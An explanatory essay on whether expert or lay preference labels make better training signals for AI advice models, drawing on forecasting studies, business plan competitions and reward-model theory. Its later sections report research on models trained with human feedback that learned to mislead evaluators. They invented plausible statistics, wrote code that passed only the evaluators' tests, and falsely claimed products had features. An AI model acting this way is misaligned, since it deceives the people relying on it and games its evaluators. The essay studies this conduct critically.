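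Experts did better in another MIT study, described in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Non-experts decided whether a mole in a photograph was cancerous, and primary care clinicians listed possible diagnoses for a skin disease. Both groups worked with and without AI help. The system gave a prediction with either a confidence level or an explanation, such as a heat map of the image or a paragraph from a language model.

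AI help made the non-experts more accurate on average, but mostly because they deferred to a system that was usually right. They trusted the language model's explanations, right or wrong, found vague or generic ones more convincing, and felt more confident in their wrong answers after reading them. Incorrect AI advice did not mislead the clinicians in the same way. They performed best when given a prediction with no explanation, and the language model's explanations helped them least.

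The study's lead author, Orson Xu, explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's against it, while a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion. People deferred more when they saw the AI's explanation before attempting their own diagnosis, which supports his account.

The two groups did different tasks, so the gap between them does not measure expertise precisely. The clinicians also had a photograph to compare with the advice. GDPval's graders likewise had the client's files, but a consultant judging advice for the furniture maker cannot check it against what the customers will be like in two years.

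### When there is nothing to check

An expert can have two different advantages over a lay rater. The expert may be more likely to notice a flaw, and may also care less about a confident tone. Suppose the confident answer contains a flaw that the hedged one avoids, and every rater who notices it prefers the hedged answer. If d is the chance that a rater notices the flaw, and t is the chance that a rater who misses it picks the confident answer anyway, then:

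chance of preferring the sounder answer = d + (1 − d) × (1 − t)

The table uses invented values.

| Rater and flaw | Notices the flaw (d) | Picks the confident answer after missing it (t) | Prefers the sounder answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay rater, arithmetic error | 20% | 70% | 44% |
| Expert, arithmetic error | 80% | 70% | 86% |
| Expert, wrong guess about customers | 20% | 70% | 44% |
| Expert who is indifferent to tone, wrong guess about customers | 20% | 50% | 60% |

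In the first three rows, experts and lay raters like confidence equally. The expert does much better than the lay rater when the flaw is an arithmetic error, but no better when experts can't detect the flaw. In the last row, the expert does better only because the tone doesn't sway them, and even then much of the 60% comes from random guesses.

The results from the MIT clinicians mainly show that experts notice more flaws. The assertiveness experiment and the moral explanations suggest that a confident tone makes lay raters less likely to notice a flaw. The financial advice study shows which style lay people choose when the recommendation is the same. None of these studies measures that preference among strategy experts, so none shows that these experts resist polished advice when there is nothing to check.

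The related evidence is mixed. The medical experts in the *NEJM AI* study gave the model's answers higher scores when they did not know the source, and the professionals who ranked revised Reddit advice put the long versions first. But the Japanese counselling experts gave low scores to a supportive, encouraging AI counsellor that several language models rated highly, even though the experts had no right answer to look up. Their training had taught them to look for more than a pleasant tone.

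Consultants also have professional standards, and one who expects every relaunch plan to include a cash forecast will notice when it is missing. But a model can meet that standard with a forecast based on invented assumptions. Citations can mislead in a similar way. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes earlier research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support. An expert who has five minutes instead of an hour may see that there are citations but not have time to check them.

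Experts can also resist advice that they should accept. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. In the paper's own experiment, people made a series of personal finance decisions with advice from an AI. The advice was always appropriate, but participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of the advice as the session went on.

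This decline was smaller when the AI withheld its advice on randomly chosen decisions and told users that it advised selectively. People who considered themselves experts then accepted more of the advice they did receive, while the others tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' response to no longer having to compare every recommendation with their own judgment. These experts were self-described, and they were deciding whether to follow advice, not rating it. But if professional raters tire in the same way, a panel that reads fifty answers in a day may judge the last ten more harshly than the first ten, even if they are equally good.

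## When outcomes are known, whose ratings were closer to them?

An expert who isn't swayed by a polished answer can still favour the wrong course. Checking whether they did requires ratings made before anyone knew the result and a record of what happened next. Researchers have both for crowdfunding campaigns and business plan competitions. The judges there did not rate advice, but they had to work out from a description how a business would fare, as someone rating advice to the furniture maker would.

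### Thirty ventures on Kickstarter

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked people and language models which technology ventures would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public helps pay for new products before they reach the market. They chose 30 American ventures, each seeking at least $10,000, whose campaigns would end soon. They collected the predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025 and placed them in a public archive before they knew the results.

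All the judges read the same summaries, each about 500 words long, which GPT-5 had written from the campaign pages. Each summary described the product, the team and the risks, but left out the venture's name, the website and the money raised so far.

The crowd was 346 managers recruited through Prolific. Each compared three pairs of ventures, wrote at least 50 words about each pair and chose the venture they expected to raise more. Together they covered every possible pair, and the researchers ranked the ventures by how many comparisons each one won. The three experts were students or recent graduates of a leading American MBA programme who had worked in fields such as investment banking, consulting or venture capital. Each expert ranked all 30 ventures from printed summaries, on camera and without search engines or AI.

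The researchers compared each ranking with the amounts raised by calculating Spearman's rank correlation, where n is the number of ventures:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0 on average. The last column of the table shows the money raised by the five ventures a judge ranked highest, divided by the money raised by the five most successful ventures.

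| Judge | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 19% |
| Crowd of managers | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest expert | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Best expert | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |

Csaszar and colleagues report in their results that the best expert put 67% of pairs in the right order, but they give roughly 60% in their introduction and discussion. Michigan Ross' *Study Finds AI Outperformed Humans in a Strategic Foresight Tournament* repeats the lower figure as "three out of five". The 67% figure is more plausible, because a rank correlation of 0.45 usually corresponds to about 65% of pairs in the right order.

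The best expert ranked the ventures more accurately than the crowd did, but the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). With only 30 ventures, a correlation had to reach about 0.31 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. The crowd and the weakest expert were both below that threshold, so there is no firm evidence that either could rank the ventures better than chance. Several models had correlations above 0.60. Gemini's lead over the crowd was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), while its lead over the best expert was borderline (p = 0.063).

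Nobody could have known in advance which expert would be the best, so a company that hired one of the three at random might have got the ranking that scored 0.04. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a similar problem among researchers in language technology, who predicted which of two research ideas would turn out better. The majority of five researchers was right in 48.9% of 45 pairs, which is about chance. Counting only the best researcher on each topic raised this to 60.0%, but the best were identified from their results on the same 45 pairs. A system built on a language model was right in 64.4%.

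### Better order, worse picks

The crowd ranked the ventures less accurately than the best expert, but the ventures it favored raised far more of the money. An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Six furniture designs seek money from the public, and an expert and a crowd each rank them.

| Design | Money raised | Expert's rank | Crowd's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | $500,000 | 3 | 1 |
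| Lamp | $40,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Chair | $20,000 | 2 | 6 |
| Shelf | $10,000 | 4 | 5 |
| Stool | $5,000 | 5 | 4 |
| Hook | $1,000 | 6 | 2 |

The expert put 13 of the 15 pairs in the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The crowd got only 8 pairs right, with a correlation of 0.20. But an investor backing the expert's top two designs would choose the lamp and the chair, which together raised $60,000. The crowd's top two, the desk and the hook, raised $501,000. The best possible pair raised $540,000, so the expert's picks raised 11% of the best possible total and the crowd's raised 93%.

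The real amounts were also very uneven. The 30 campaigns raised $1.33 million. More than a third of it ($481,926) went to a ring that helps heavy keyboard users control a computer, and almost another third ($428,684) to a modular vacuum cleaner. Fourteen ventures raised less than $1,000. Pairwise accuracy weights every pair equally, so correctly ordering two apps that raised $10 and $14 counts as much as correctly ordering the ring and either app.

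The amounts also show that the crowd's whole advantage over the best expert came from one venture. A top five without the ring, or without the vacuum cleaner, could capture at most 66% of the money. The crowd captured 85%, so its top five must have included both. The best expert captured 50%. That share would have been at least 78% with both ventures and at most 27% with neither, so the expert must have picked exactly one of them. Replacing one of the expert's smaller picks with the missing one would have raised the share to about 85% or more.

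The furniture maker, unlike an investor, can follow only one course, so a rater who can usually pick the better of two options is more useful to it than one who spots rare big successes. But some mistakes are much more harmful than others, and a preference label doesn't show whether the rejected answer would have lost the firm a few sales or bankrupted it.

### Who were the crowd and the experts?

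Csaszar and colleagues recruited managers who said they had experience evaluating business alternatives. The experts had worked in finance or consulting but were not veteran investors, and the researchers did not choose them for knowledge of crowdfunding. The tournament therefore compares two groups with some business experience and cannot show how either would compare with people who have none.

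The two groups also did different tasks. An expert could spread all 30 summaries on a table and rearrange them, whereas a manager saw only six. But each expert's ranking depended on one person, while the crowd's ranking pooled about 1,040 comparisons made by 346 managers, and each venture appeared in about 69 of them. A panel of 30 such experts might have done better than any of the three experts did alone, or it might have repeated an error they all shared.

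The managers may also have had a slightly different aim. They could earn a bonus for accuracy, which their information sheet described as how closely their forecasts matched "the collective wisdom of the crowd". A manager who took the sheet literally had a reason to guess what other managers would choose, although the researchers planned to pay the bonuses after the real results came in.

GPT-5's summaries probably helped the crowd in the tournament, because they described every venture under the same headings and in the same plain style, so a polished campaign page could not influence the ratings. In Gimpel and colleagues' study of climate proposals, online workers gave a lot of weight to presentation, especially on specialised subjects. People who rate a language model's answers see them without this standardisation, so presentation can still sway them.

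Funds raised reflect what thousands of members of the public chose to pay for, which a crowd of consumers may be well placed to predict. They do not show whether the company delivered the product or made a profit.

### Theatre projects that only the crowd backed

Mollick and Nanda (2016), in *Wisdom or Madness?*, compared how crowds and experts judged 120 projects in theatre, a field where one might expect their tastes to differ. Each project had sought at least $10,000 on Kickstarter between 2009 and 2012. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, half reached their target. The 30 experts had all evaluated grant applications for national bodies such as the National Endowment for the Arts. Each reviewed six projects, with videos and photographs much like those the public had seen, and said how much of each project's target they would fund if they had unlimited money.

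The experts agreed with the crowd 57% to 62% of the time. They were twice as likely to rank a project first if the crowd had funded it, and more than twice as likely to rank it last if the crowd had not. The agreement was far from close, although Mollick and Nanda call it significant. If the percentages count matching decisions to fund or not, guessing would have produced 50% agreement, and kappa is only 0.14 to 0.24.

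When the groups disagreed, the crowd had usually funded a project that the experts would have turned down. Those projects stood out more for their presentation than their quality, with good use of video and pictures or many rewards for backers. This looks like the tendency to be swayed by presentation that lay raters showed elsewhere, and someone with only the ratings would probably have concluded that the crowd was wrong.

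Mollick and Nanda followed up the funded projects, some of which had grown from a single night into recurring performances. They found no difference in outcomes between projects that only the crowd had backed and those that the experts also liked. An expert veto would have stopped projects that did as well as the ones the experts approved.

Projects that the experts loved and the crowd rejected usually had no money to go ahead, so nobody knows whether they would have succeeded, and the comparison could not count them in the experts' favour. The results show only that the experts' approval added little once the crowd had approved. Whether the crowd made better choices overall remains unknown.

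Theatre backers are also potential audience members, so their enthusiasm helps a show succeed. The nearest equivalent for the furniture maker is its customers, who know better than most consultants whether they would pay more for a table, but know nothing about how long the firm's cash will last.

### Expert panels in Ghana and Nigeria

Two business plan competitions provide a longer-term test of expert ratings against results. Neither included crowd raters, so they can show whether expert ratings predict success but not whether lay ratings would predict it better.

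In *Identifying Gazelles*, Fafchamps and Woodruff (2014) ran a competition for small firms in Ghana, hoping to find the few that would grow fast. Of 335 applicants, about 140 wrote a business plan of six to eight pages and presented it. Panels of three or four consultants and successful business owners read the plans, listened to each applicant for 15 minutes and asked questions for another 15. Each judge then scored the firm's growth potential from 0 to 100. The researchers surveyed the firms one and two years later and combined employees, sales, profits and investment into one measure of growth.

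The judges often disagreed. For a typical firm, the highest and lowest scores were 1.2 standard deviations apart, even after the researchers adjusted for how strict each judge was. But the panel's average score predicted growth. Firms that scored one standard deviation higher grew 0.16 standard deviations more.

Fafchamps and Woodruff had also interviewed the owners beforehand, which is much cheaper than using a panel. Their survey covered access to credit, management practices and ability, which they measured by schooling, reasoning puzzles, memory, arithmetic and financial knowledge. Together with the usual controls, such as the firm's initial size, the survey answers explained 36.1% of the variation in growth and the panel scores explained 33.7%. The controls account for much of both figures. Adding the panel scores to the survey explained another 1.6 percentage points, so the judges had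 noticed a little that the survey missed.

The Nigerian competition, YouWiN!, was far larger. McKenzie and Sansone report in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* that its organisers received almost 24,000 applications in 2011, invited the best 6,000 applicants to a training course and then collected 4,517 business plans. Lagos Business School's enterprise centre and the accounting firm PwC selected twenty judges, who marked the plans out of 100 on ten criteria. The judges knew local business conditions well and had practised on sample plans. The 1,200 winners received an average of almost $50,000 each.

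Because the grants made firms grow, McKenzie and Sansone analysed winners and non-winners separately, with more than 1,050 firms in each group. The table shows how results after three years differed for plans that scored ten points higher, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published figures.

| Result after three years | Non-winners | Winners | Winners, allowing for size of grant |
|---|---|---|---|
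| Chance of running a business, in percentage points | −0.2 (± 2.7) | 0.0 (± 1.2) | −0.3 (± 1.2) |
| Number of employees | −0.02 (± 0.33) | +0.88 (± 0.61) | +0.49 (± 0.60) |

The judges' scores did not predict sales or profits in either group. They were associated only with employment among the winners, partly because firms with higher scores received larger grants. This association was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for grant size, but it became significant again when they also adjusted for the owner's age, sex, ability and other characteristics, so the judges may have had some idea of which winners would hire. The association was still slight, and the World Bank's *Can predicting successful entrepreneurship go beyond “choose smart guys in their 30s”?* reports that the judges' scores explained less than 2% of the variation in results.

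The firms turned out quite differently, so a lack of variation does not explain this. Among winners still in business, a firm at the 90th percentile for number of employees had five times as many as one at the 10th.

Some of the judges' marks were more informative than the total. Among non-winners, the mark for the owner's management ability predicted survival, employment, sales and profits, even after the researchers corrected for the number of marks they tested. It did not predict any of these among winners. The mark for the judges' overall impression of the firm's chances did not predict success in either group, and it was associated with lower profits among winners. A preference label is also an overall impression, so it could hide a sound judgment about one part of an answer.

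In one comparison, a test with 12 visual reasoning puzzles predicted who would be running a business better than the judges' scores did. The researchers used part of their data to build simple predictions and tried them on 216 non-winners they had set aside. Predictions from the puzzle scores were right 67.1% of the time, compared with 58.8% for predictions from the judges' scores, which was no better than assuming that everyone would be running a business. The margins of error overlap. The applicants also took the test after the competition, so the researchers had to assume that the applicants' scores would have been much the same before it.

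### Why did judges do better in Ghana?

Sample size alone cannot explain the difference between the two countries. Among non-winners in Nigeria, a score one standard deviation higher went with almost no difference in employment. In the units of the Ghanaian result, the margin of error allows for about 0.06 at most, well below Ghana's 0.16. Among Nigerian winners the figure was about 0.10, or 0.06 after allowing for grants. But the Ghanaian result comes from only 140 firms, so the true effect there could be a good deal smaller than 0.16. The competitions also differed in several ways at once.

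| | Ghana | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | All already trading | 63% not yet started |
| What judges saw | Short plan, presentation and answers to questions | Anonymous plan averaging 13,000 words |
| Judges for each plan | Three or four | Apparently one |
| Earlier selection | Applicants could drop out | Organisers chose the top quarter of applicants |
| Results | After one and two years | After three years |

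Live questioning may be the explanation, but its contribution is unknown because Fafchamps and Woodruff did not report how well the written marks alone predicted growth. A consultant may have written an owner's impressive cash forecast, but the owner has to answer questions about it alone. In Ghana, the total for the written plan had a correlation of only 0.47 with the final score for growth potential, so the meeting probably changed many of the judges' opinions. In Nigeria, the only mark that predicted well among non-winners was for the ability to manage, which a conversation might reveal. Fitzgerald and Ray found that judges at an American accelerator stopped favouring founders like themselves once the judges interviewed founders together.

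The extra judges would have helped even without any questions. If one judge's intraclass correlation was 0.20, the average of four would have reached 0.50. The Nigerian organisers had an outside team re-mark 204 of the plans, and its mean score was within 0.4 points of the original. But two judges can give the same mean score while disagreeing about every plan, so this is little evidence of how reliable each score was. Fafchamps and Woodruff also averaged four measures of growth, which removes some of the luck from the results.

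Pre-screening could have made the Nigerian judges' task harder, because if the organisers had removed the weakest applicants, those who remained would differ less in the qualities judges look for. About 64% of those invited to the training had a university education, compared with 5.5% of young Nigerians. In Ghana, the panel's scores seemed more useful for separating weak firms from the rest than for ranking the strong ones. When Fafchamps and Woodruff left out the quarter of firms the panel had rated lowest, its scores no longer significantly predicted growth. However, that test was partly biased against the panel because they had used its own scores to choose which firms to leave out.

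McKenzie and Sansone doubt that this is the main reason. Some of the Nigerian plans still scored as low as 3 out of 100. If judges were good only at spotting bad plans, firms with very low scores should have done clearly worse than the others, but they did not. The applicants also still differed in ways that mattered, since age and scores on the reasoning puzzles predicted how non-winners would do.

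The longer wait may have mattered, because three years leave more time for a recession, an illness or a new competitor to upset a sound plan. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the same puzzles predicted results over those three years. Fafchamps and Woodruff even suggest that a longer wait might have made their panels look better at picking out the strongest firms. The age of the firms seems at least as important. The Ghanaian firms had been trading for nine years on average, according to *Gazelles in Ghana*, a summary by the poverty research network J-PAL. Judges there could ask owners how they ran their businesses, while most of the Nigerian applicants could only describe a business they had not yet started.

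The judges could not see an owner's age or sex, so McKenzie and Sansone removed both from their statistical models to test whether this had put the judges at a disadvantage. The models still predicted better than the judges did. The judges also do not seem to have favored firms that would benefit most from a grant over those most likely to succeed, because grants did not help firms with higher scores any more than the others.

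Someone who rates a language model's advice is in much the same position as the Nigerian judges. The rater usually works alone from written text and cannot ask the furniture maker how its current products are selling.

### When is expert intuition worth trusting?

The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman came from opposing camps on expert intuition. Klein had studied how intuition helps people under pressure, such as firefighters, while Kahneman had studied the puzzling choices people make under uncertainty (McKinsey, *Strategic decisions*). In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that whether to trust an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. Fafchamps and Woodruff summarise this view as three conditions: the outcomes are reasonably predictable, the expert has made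 many such judgments, and feedback on them is rapid and continuous. Where these conditions are missing, a simple formula that adds up a few traits is likely to predict better than the expert.

Kickstarter meets two of these conditions. Its results were fairly predictable, since the best model put 79% of pairs in the right order from the same 500 words that the people read. The results also become public within weeks. But the MBA investors probably lacked practice. Someone who predicted a few hundred campaigns and checked each result might do much better, but the tournament included no such person.

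In Nigeria, success was hard to predict. McKenzie and Sansone applied three machine learning methods to 566 facts about each applicant and business, and none explained more than about 15% of the variation in employment, sales or profits among firms left out of the training data. These facts did not include the text of the plans, which may have contained more clues, though the judges had the text and still did badly. Because this was the competition's first year, the judges could not check how earlier entrants with high marks had fared.

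The result from Ghana is a partial exception. Fafchamps and Woodruff thought that most of their judges were not used to picking out fast-growing firms and had probably received little feedback, but the judges' scores still predicted growth. They suggest that small firms in poorer countries differ so much in potential that even an unpractised judge can see some of the differences. The same could be true of advice. A consultant doesn't need a record of past relaunches to see that a firm with two weeks' cash should not attempt one, though choosing between two sensible plans is harder.

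Much strategic advice fails the feedback condition. Suppose that 70% of small firms with at least six months' cash survive a premium relaunch, compared with 50% of those with less. A consultant would need to see about 90 firms of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. At four relaunches a year, that would take 45 years. A bank loan officer who starts following 20 small firms a month could collect as many cases in nine months, but would then have to wait for the results.

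Even over a long career, experts can learn the wrong lesson if they see only some of the outcomes. An investor learns what happened to the ventures that got funding but often hears little about those that didn't. A consultant may never hear from the clients whose relaunches failed.

Strategic advice can still involve judgments that experts have had a chance to learn to make. An accountant who sees many firms' books every month soon finds out which cash forecasts were too hopeful. A manager at an online furniture shop who changes prices every week can learn how customers usually respond to a 10% cut, as long as the market stays much the same. A shop that offers one premium piece to existing customers also sees the result within months. Experts get far less practice at entering a foreign market, buying a competitor or repositioning a whole brand, and each case differs from the last.

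The furniture maker's hedged answer combines several of these judgments. An experienced consultant may have good reason to trust their sense that the cash will run out, but very little reason to trust their sense that the premium line's chance of success is 55% rather than 35%.

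## What does a model learn when it is trained on expert preferences?

A consultant who prefers the hedged answer may be right about the furniture maker's cash and wrong about the premium line's chances. The preference label combines both judgments with the consultant's opinion of the writing, and perhaps with whether the advice was the kind consultants usually give. The reward model has to learn from thousands of such labels which qualities make experts prefer an answer, and the language model then learns to write answers with more of those qualities.

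### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is a logistic function. If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The formula assumes that raters make random errors, so the lower-scoring answer sometimes wins.

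*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences. The reward model scores both answers, and the logistic function turns the difference between the scores into a probability for the rater's choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is 0.13 if the model gave the rater's choice an 88% chance, and 2.13 if the model gave it a 12% chance. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty across all labels.

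A label doesn't record why the rater chose an answer, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out, so the reward model has to rely on patterns across many choices. Suppose consultants usually prefer answers with a cash forecast, and those answers also tend to be longer. Length will then predict the consultants' choices almost as well as the forecast does, and the model may learn to reward length. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) likewise says that reward models pick up surface cues because those cues predict the chosen answer in the training data. Its remedy is to retrain the model with more weight on some pairs of answers and less on others.

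### Quality, polish and received opinion

Suppose that three things affect a rater's choice: the quality of the recommended decision, the polish of the writing, and how well the recommendation fits received opinion, meaning what the profession usually advises. Each has a weight:

score of A − score of B = (weight on quality × A's lead in quality) + (weight on polish × A's lead in polish) + (weight on fit × A's lead in fit)

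A rater's choice depends on this difference plus a random error, which the logistic function allows for.

In this invented example, a new timber supplier has cut the furniture maker's costs so much that the maker would do best to sell a plain, cheap table. Answer A recommends this. Answer B recommends a premium relaunch, as most consultants would. A is 1 point better than B, 1 point less polished, and 1 point further from received opinion. The last row of the table shows what would happen if A fitted received opinion as well as B did.

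| Raters | Weights on quality, polish and fit | A's lead in score | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.5, 1.5, 0 | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0 | 27% |
| Experts | 1.0, 0.3, 1.2 | 1.0 − 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.5 | 38% |
| Experts, if A fits equally well | 1.0, 0.3, 1.2 | 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 67% |

The experts give quality twice as much weight as the crowd does and polish a fifth as much, but they still choose the worse answer more than half the time. They would favour the better answer, A, only if their weight on fit were below 0.7.

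Giving weight to conventional wisdom can be reasonable, because it often reflects the experience of many firms. If the better answer were also the more conventional one by 1 point, these experts would choose it 87% of the time. Experts who ignored convention would choose the better answer 67% of the time, whether or not it was conventional. So if the better answer is always the less polished one, giving weight to convention makes the experts more accurate overall as long as the more conventional answer is better in more than about 59% of pairs. But it makes them less accurate for firms that need unusual advice.

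A developer might try to solve the problem by hiring more raters. The next table shows how often A would win a majority vote if their random errors were independent.

| Raters | One rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 27% | 18% | 0.7% |
| Experts | 38% | 32% | 10% |
| Experts, if A fits equally well | 67% | 74% | 96% |

Adding more raters removes random error. This helps when experts tend to prefer the better answer. When they tend to prefer the worse one, the better answer wins only through random error, so adding raters makes it win less often.

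Majority votes also change what the reward model learns. Trained on the experts' individual labels, it would estimate that A trails by 0.5, and more labels would make that estimate more precise. If it were trained on the majority verdicts of panels of 25 instead, A would win only 10% of the time, and the model would overstate the experts' mild shared preference by estimating that A trails by 2.1.

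### How training magnifies a lean

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed what happens when a language model trains against such scores. They were studying sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's belief even when it is false or unsound. Developers usually reward high-scoring answers but penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, this changes the odds between two answers as follows:

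new odds of A against B = old odds × e^(β × (score of A − score of B))

Here β is how hard training pushes the model towards high scores. Suppose β is 4 and the model originally gave A and B equally often. Training on the experts' scores reduces A's share from 50% to 12%, and training on the crowd's reduces it to 2%. The experts chose B 62% of the time, but the model trained on their scores gives B 88% of the time. Better labels would still have helped a little, by keeping A's share at 12% instead of 2%.

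Shapira and colleagues assumed an unlimited supply of labels, so a shortage of labels doesn't cause the problem they describe. They also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score.

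They then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. On questions where agreement scored higher, generating more replies made the chosen reply more likely to agree with the user. On the other questions, which were the majority, it made the chosen reply more likely to correct the user. Selecting more strongly for high scores would therefore often have improved the replies.

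Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs. If so, the bias should be worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Suppose the owner of a furniture company asks a model why sales fell. One reason to prefer an outside consultant's rating to the owner's is that the consultant has no attachment to the owner's theory. But a lay rater who has never heard of the company has the same advantage, and the consultant may hold mistaken beliefs that are common in consulting.

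### Learning experts' choices between reports

Lv and colleagues used experts' choices between pairs of research reports to train a model that writes weighted scoring criteria for each request. Another language model scores both reports from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the report with the higher weighted average wins. During training, the model received a reward when its criteria picked the report that most of the experts had preferred.

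The best version had an accuracy of 65.7%. The same model reached 61.5% when it was trained, without the experts' choices, to write criteria that another language model considered good. It therefore seems to have learned something about the experts' preferences from their labels that it did not learn from another language model's opinion. Criteria that GPT-5 wrote without this training reached 60.8%, and a fixed set of general criteria written by people reached 48.8%, about the same as guessing. With roughly 565 test pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about four points. All of these figures measure agreement with the experts, including any mistakes they share.

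Lv and colleagues also used the criteria to train a system that writes research reports. On a benchmark of 100 research requests, its overall score rose from 41.8 to 49.3, compared with 43.4 when the training used GPT-5's criteria. This sizeable gain shows that expert labels on one set of reports can improve a system's marks on another. But language models gave those marks, judging comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well the reports followed instructions. Nobody acted on the reports, so we don't know whether they would have led to better decisions.

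To find out what a model learns from expert preferences, a developer could train one model on strategy experts' preferences and another on a crowd's, then compare outcomes for many firms that followed each model's advice. Lv and colleagues' experiment covers only the training, with skilled readers instead of strategy specialists.

### When wrong answers became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024), an influential early experiment, compared human approval with correctness before and after training. It used small models that are now several generations old. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and another wrote short programs. The researchers had the right answers to the reading questions and a full set of tests for the programs.

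The reading model was trained in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people checked programs in a pilot study.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated answers for the reading task and had three minutes per answer. Ten engineering and computer science students evaluated the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. The last column of the table covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

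| What the model trained on | Change in evaluators' approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | +14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training improved the models' accuracy little, if at all. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a later theoretical paper, contrasts the 9.4-point gain in approval with a 1.8-point fall in true performance. Evaluators of the model trained on judgments of similar arguments were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

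Wen and colleagues found that before training, the reading model's argument sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which made its errors easier to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. In one case, an evaluator accepted a wrong answer and cited its made-up statistics as the reason. The trained programming model produced code that was harder to read but passed the three to five tests that evaluators typically wrote, even when it failed many others.

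When the researchers rewarded the models for being right, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests the imperfect reward caused the problem. It is also a good reason to use expert labels, because a reward closer to correctness should produce a better model.

However, Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill, so their results can't show how much experts would help. The evaluators already had relevant experience and could consult the passage or program. In the reading task, groups of three to five people determined the correct answers by reading the passage without a time limit, but unlimited reading time would not produce a correct answer to the furniture maker's question.

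Training on experts' labels could also teach a model to make mistakes that experts tend to miss. For example, whether a model learns to make realistic cash forecasts depends on how often the consultants labeling its advice catch unrealistic ones.

### Rating advice after its consequences

Immediate ratings depend on what the rater expects to happen, and the advice itself can distort that expectation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested showing raters simulated consequences before they rate the advice, and called the resulting ratings hindsight feedback.

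Their main experiment used a simulated shop. A customer who wanted a television with a particular feature could choose one of three televisions or buy nothing. The chatbot could see a list of features that the customer could not. The researchers scored each result by how useful it actually was to the customer. Buying a television without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying one with the feature scored the price of the cheapest suitable television divided by the price paid, so the best score was 1.

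A larger language model simulated the customer and supplied the preference labels. In one version, it compared two conversations before it was shown whether the purchase had the required feature, and in the other, it compared them afterward. The researchers trained a separate chatbot on each set of labels, then recruited 200 people to each shop with one of the two.

| Result with human shoppers | Chatbot trained on immediate labels | Chatbot trained on hindsight labels |
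|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True usefulness, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the result, the shoppers were almost equally satisfied with the two chatbots. On average, those who used the chatbot trained on immediate labels would have been better off buying nothing. An expert on televisions might have doubted some of that chatbot's claims but couldn't have checked them without seeing the list of features.

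The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. Exaggerating can raise a customer's hopes, but it doesn't change the simulated television, so it no longer earns the chatbot a better label. In another experiment, when the chatbot's own small model simulated the consequences instead of the larger one, true usefulness fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, compared with −0.71 when training on immediate labels.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined how training on immediate labels changed the chatbot's claims about whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, it claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. The share of cases in which it admitted not knowing fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. When its list showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

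The researchers also estimated the probability the model assigned to each claim. They concluded that training had reduced the model's truthfulness more than the accuracy of its estimates. A model giving strategic advice may similarly have a reasonable estimate of a plan's chance of success, such as 55%, but learn to promise success because raters prefer confident answers.

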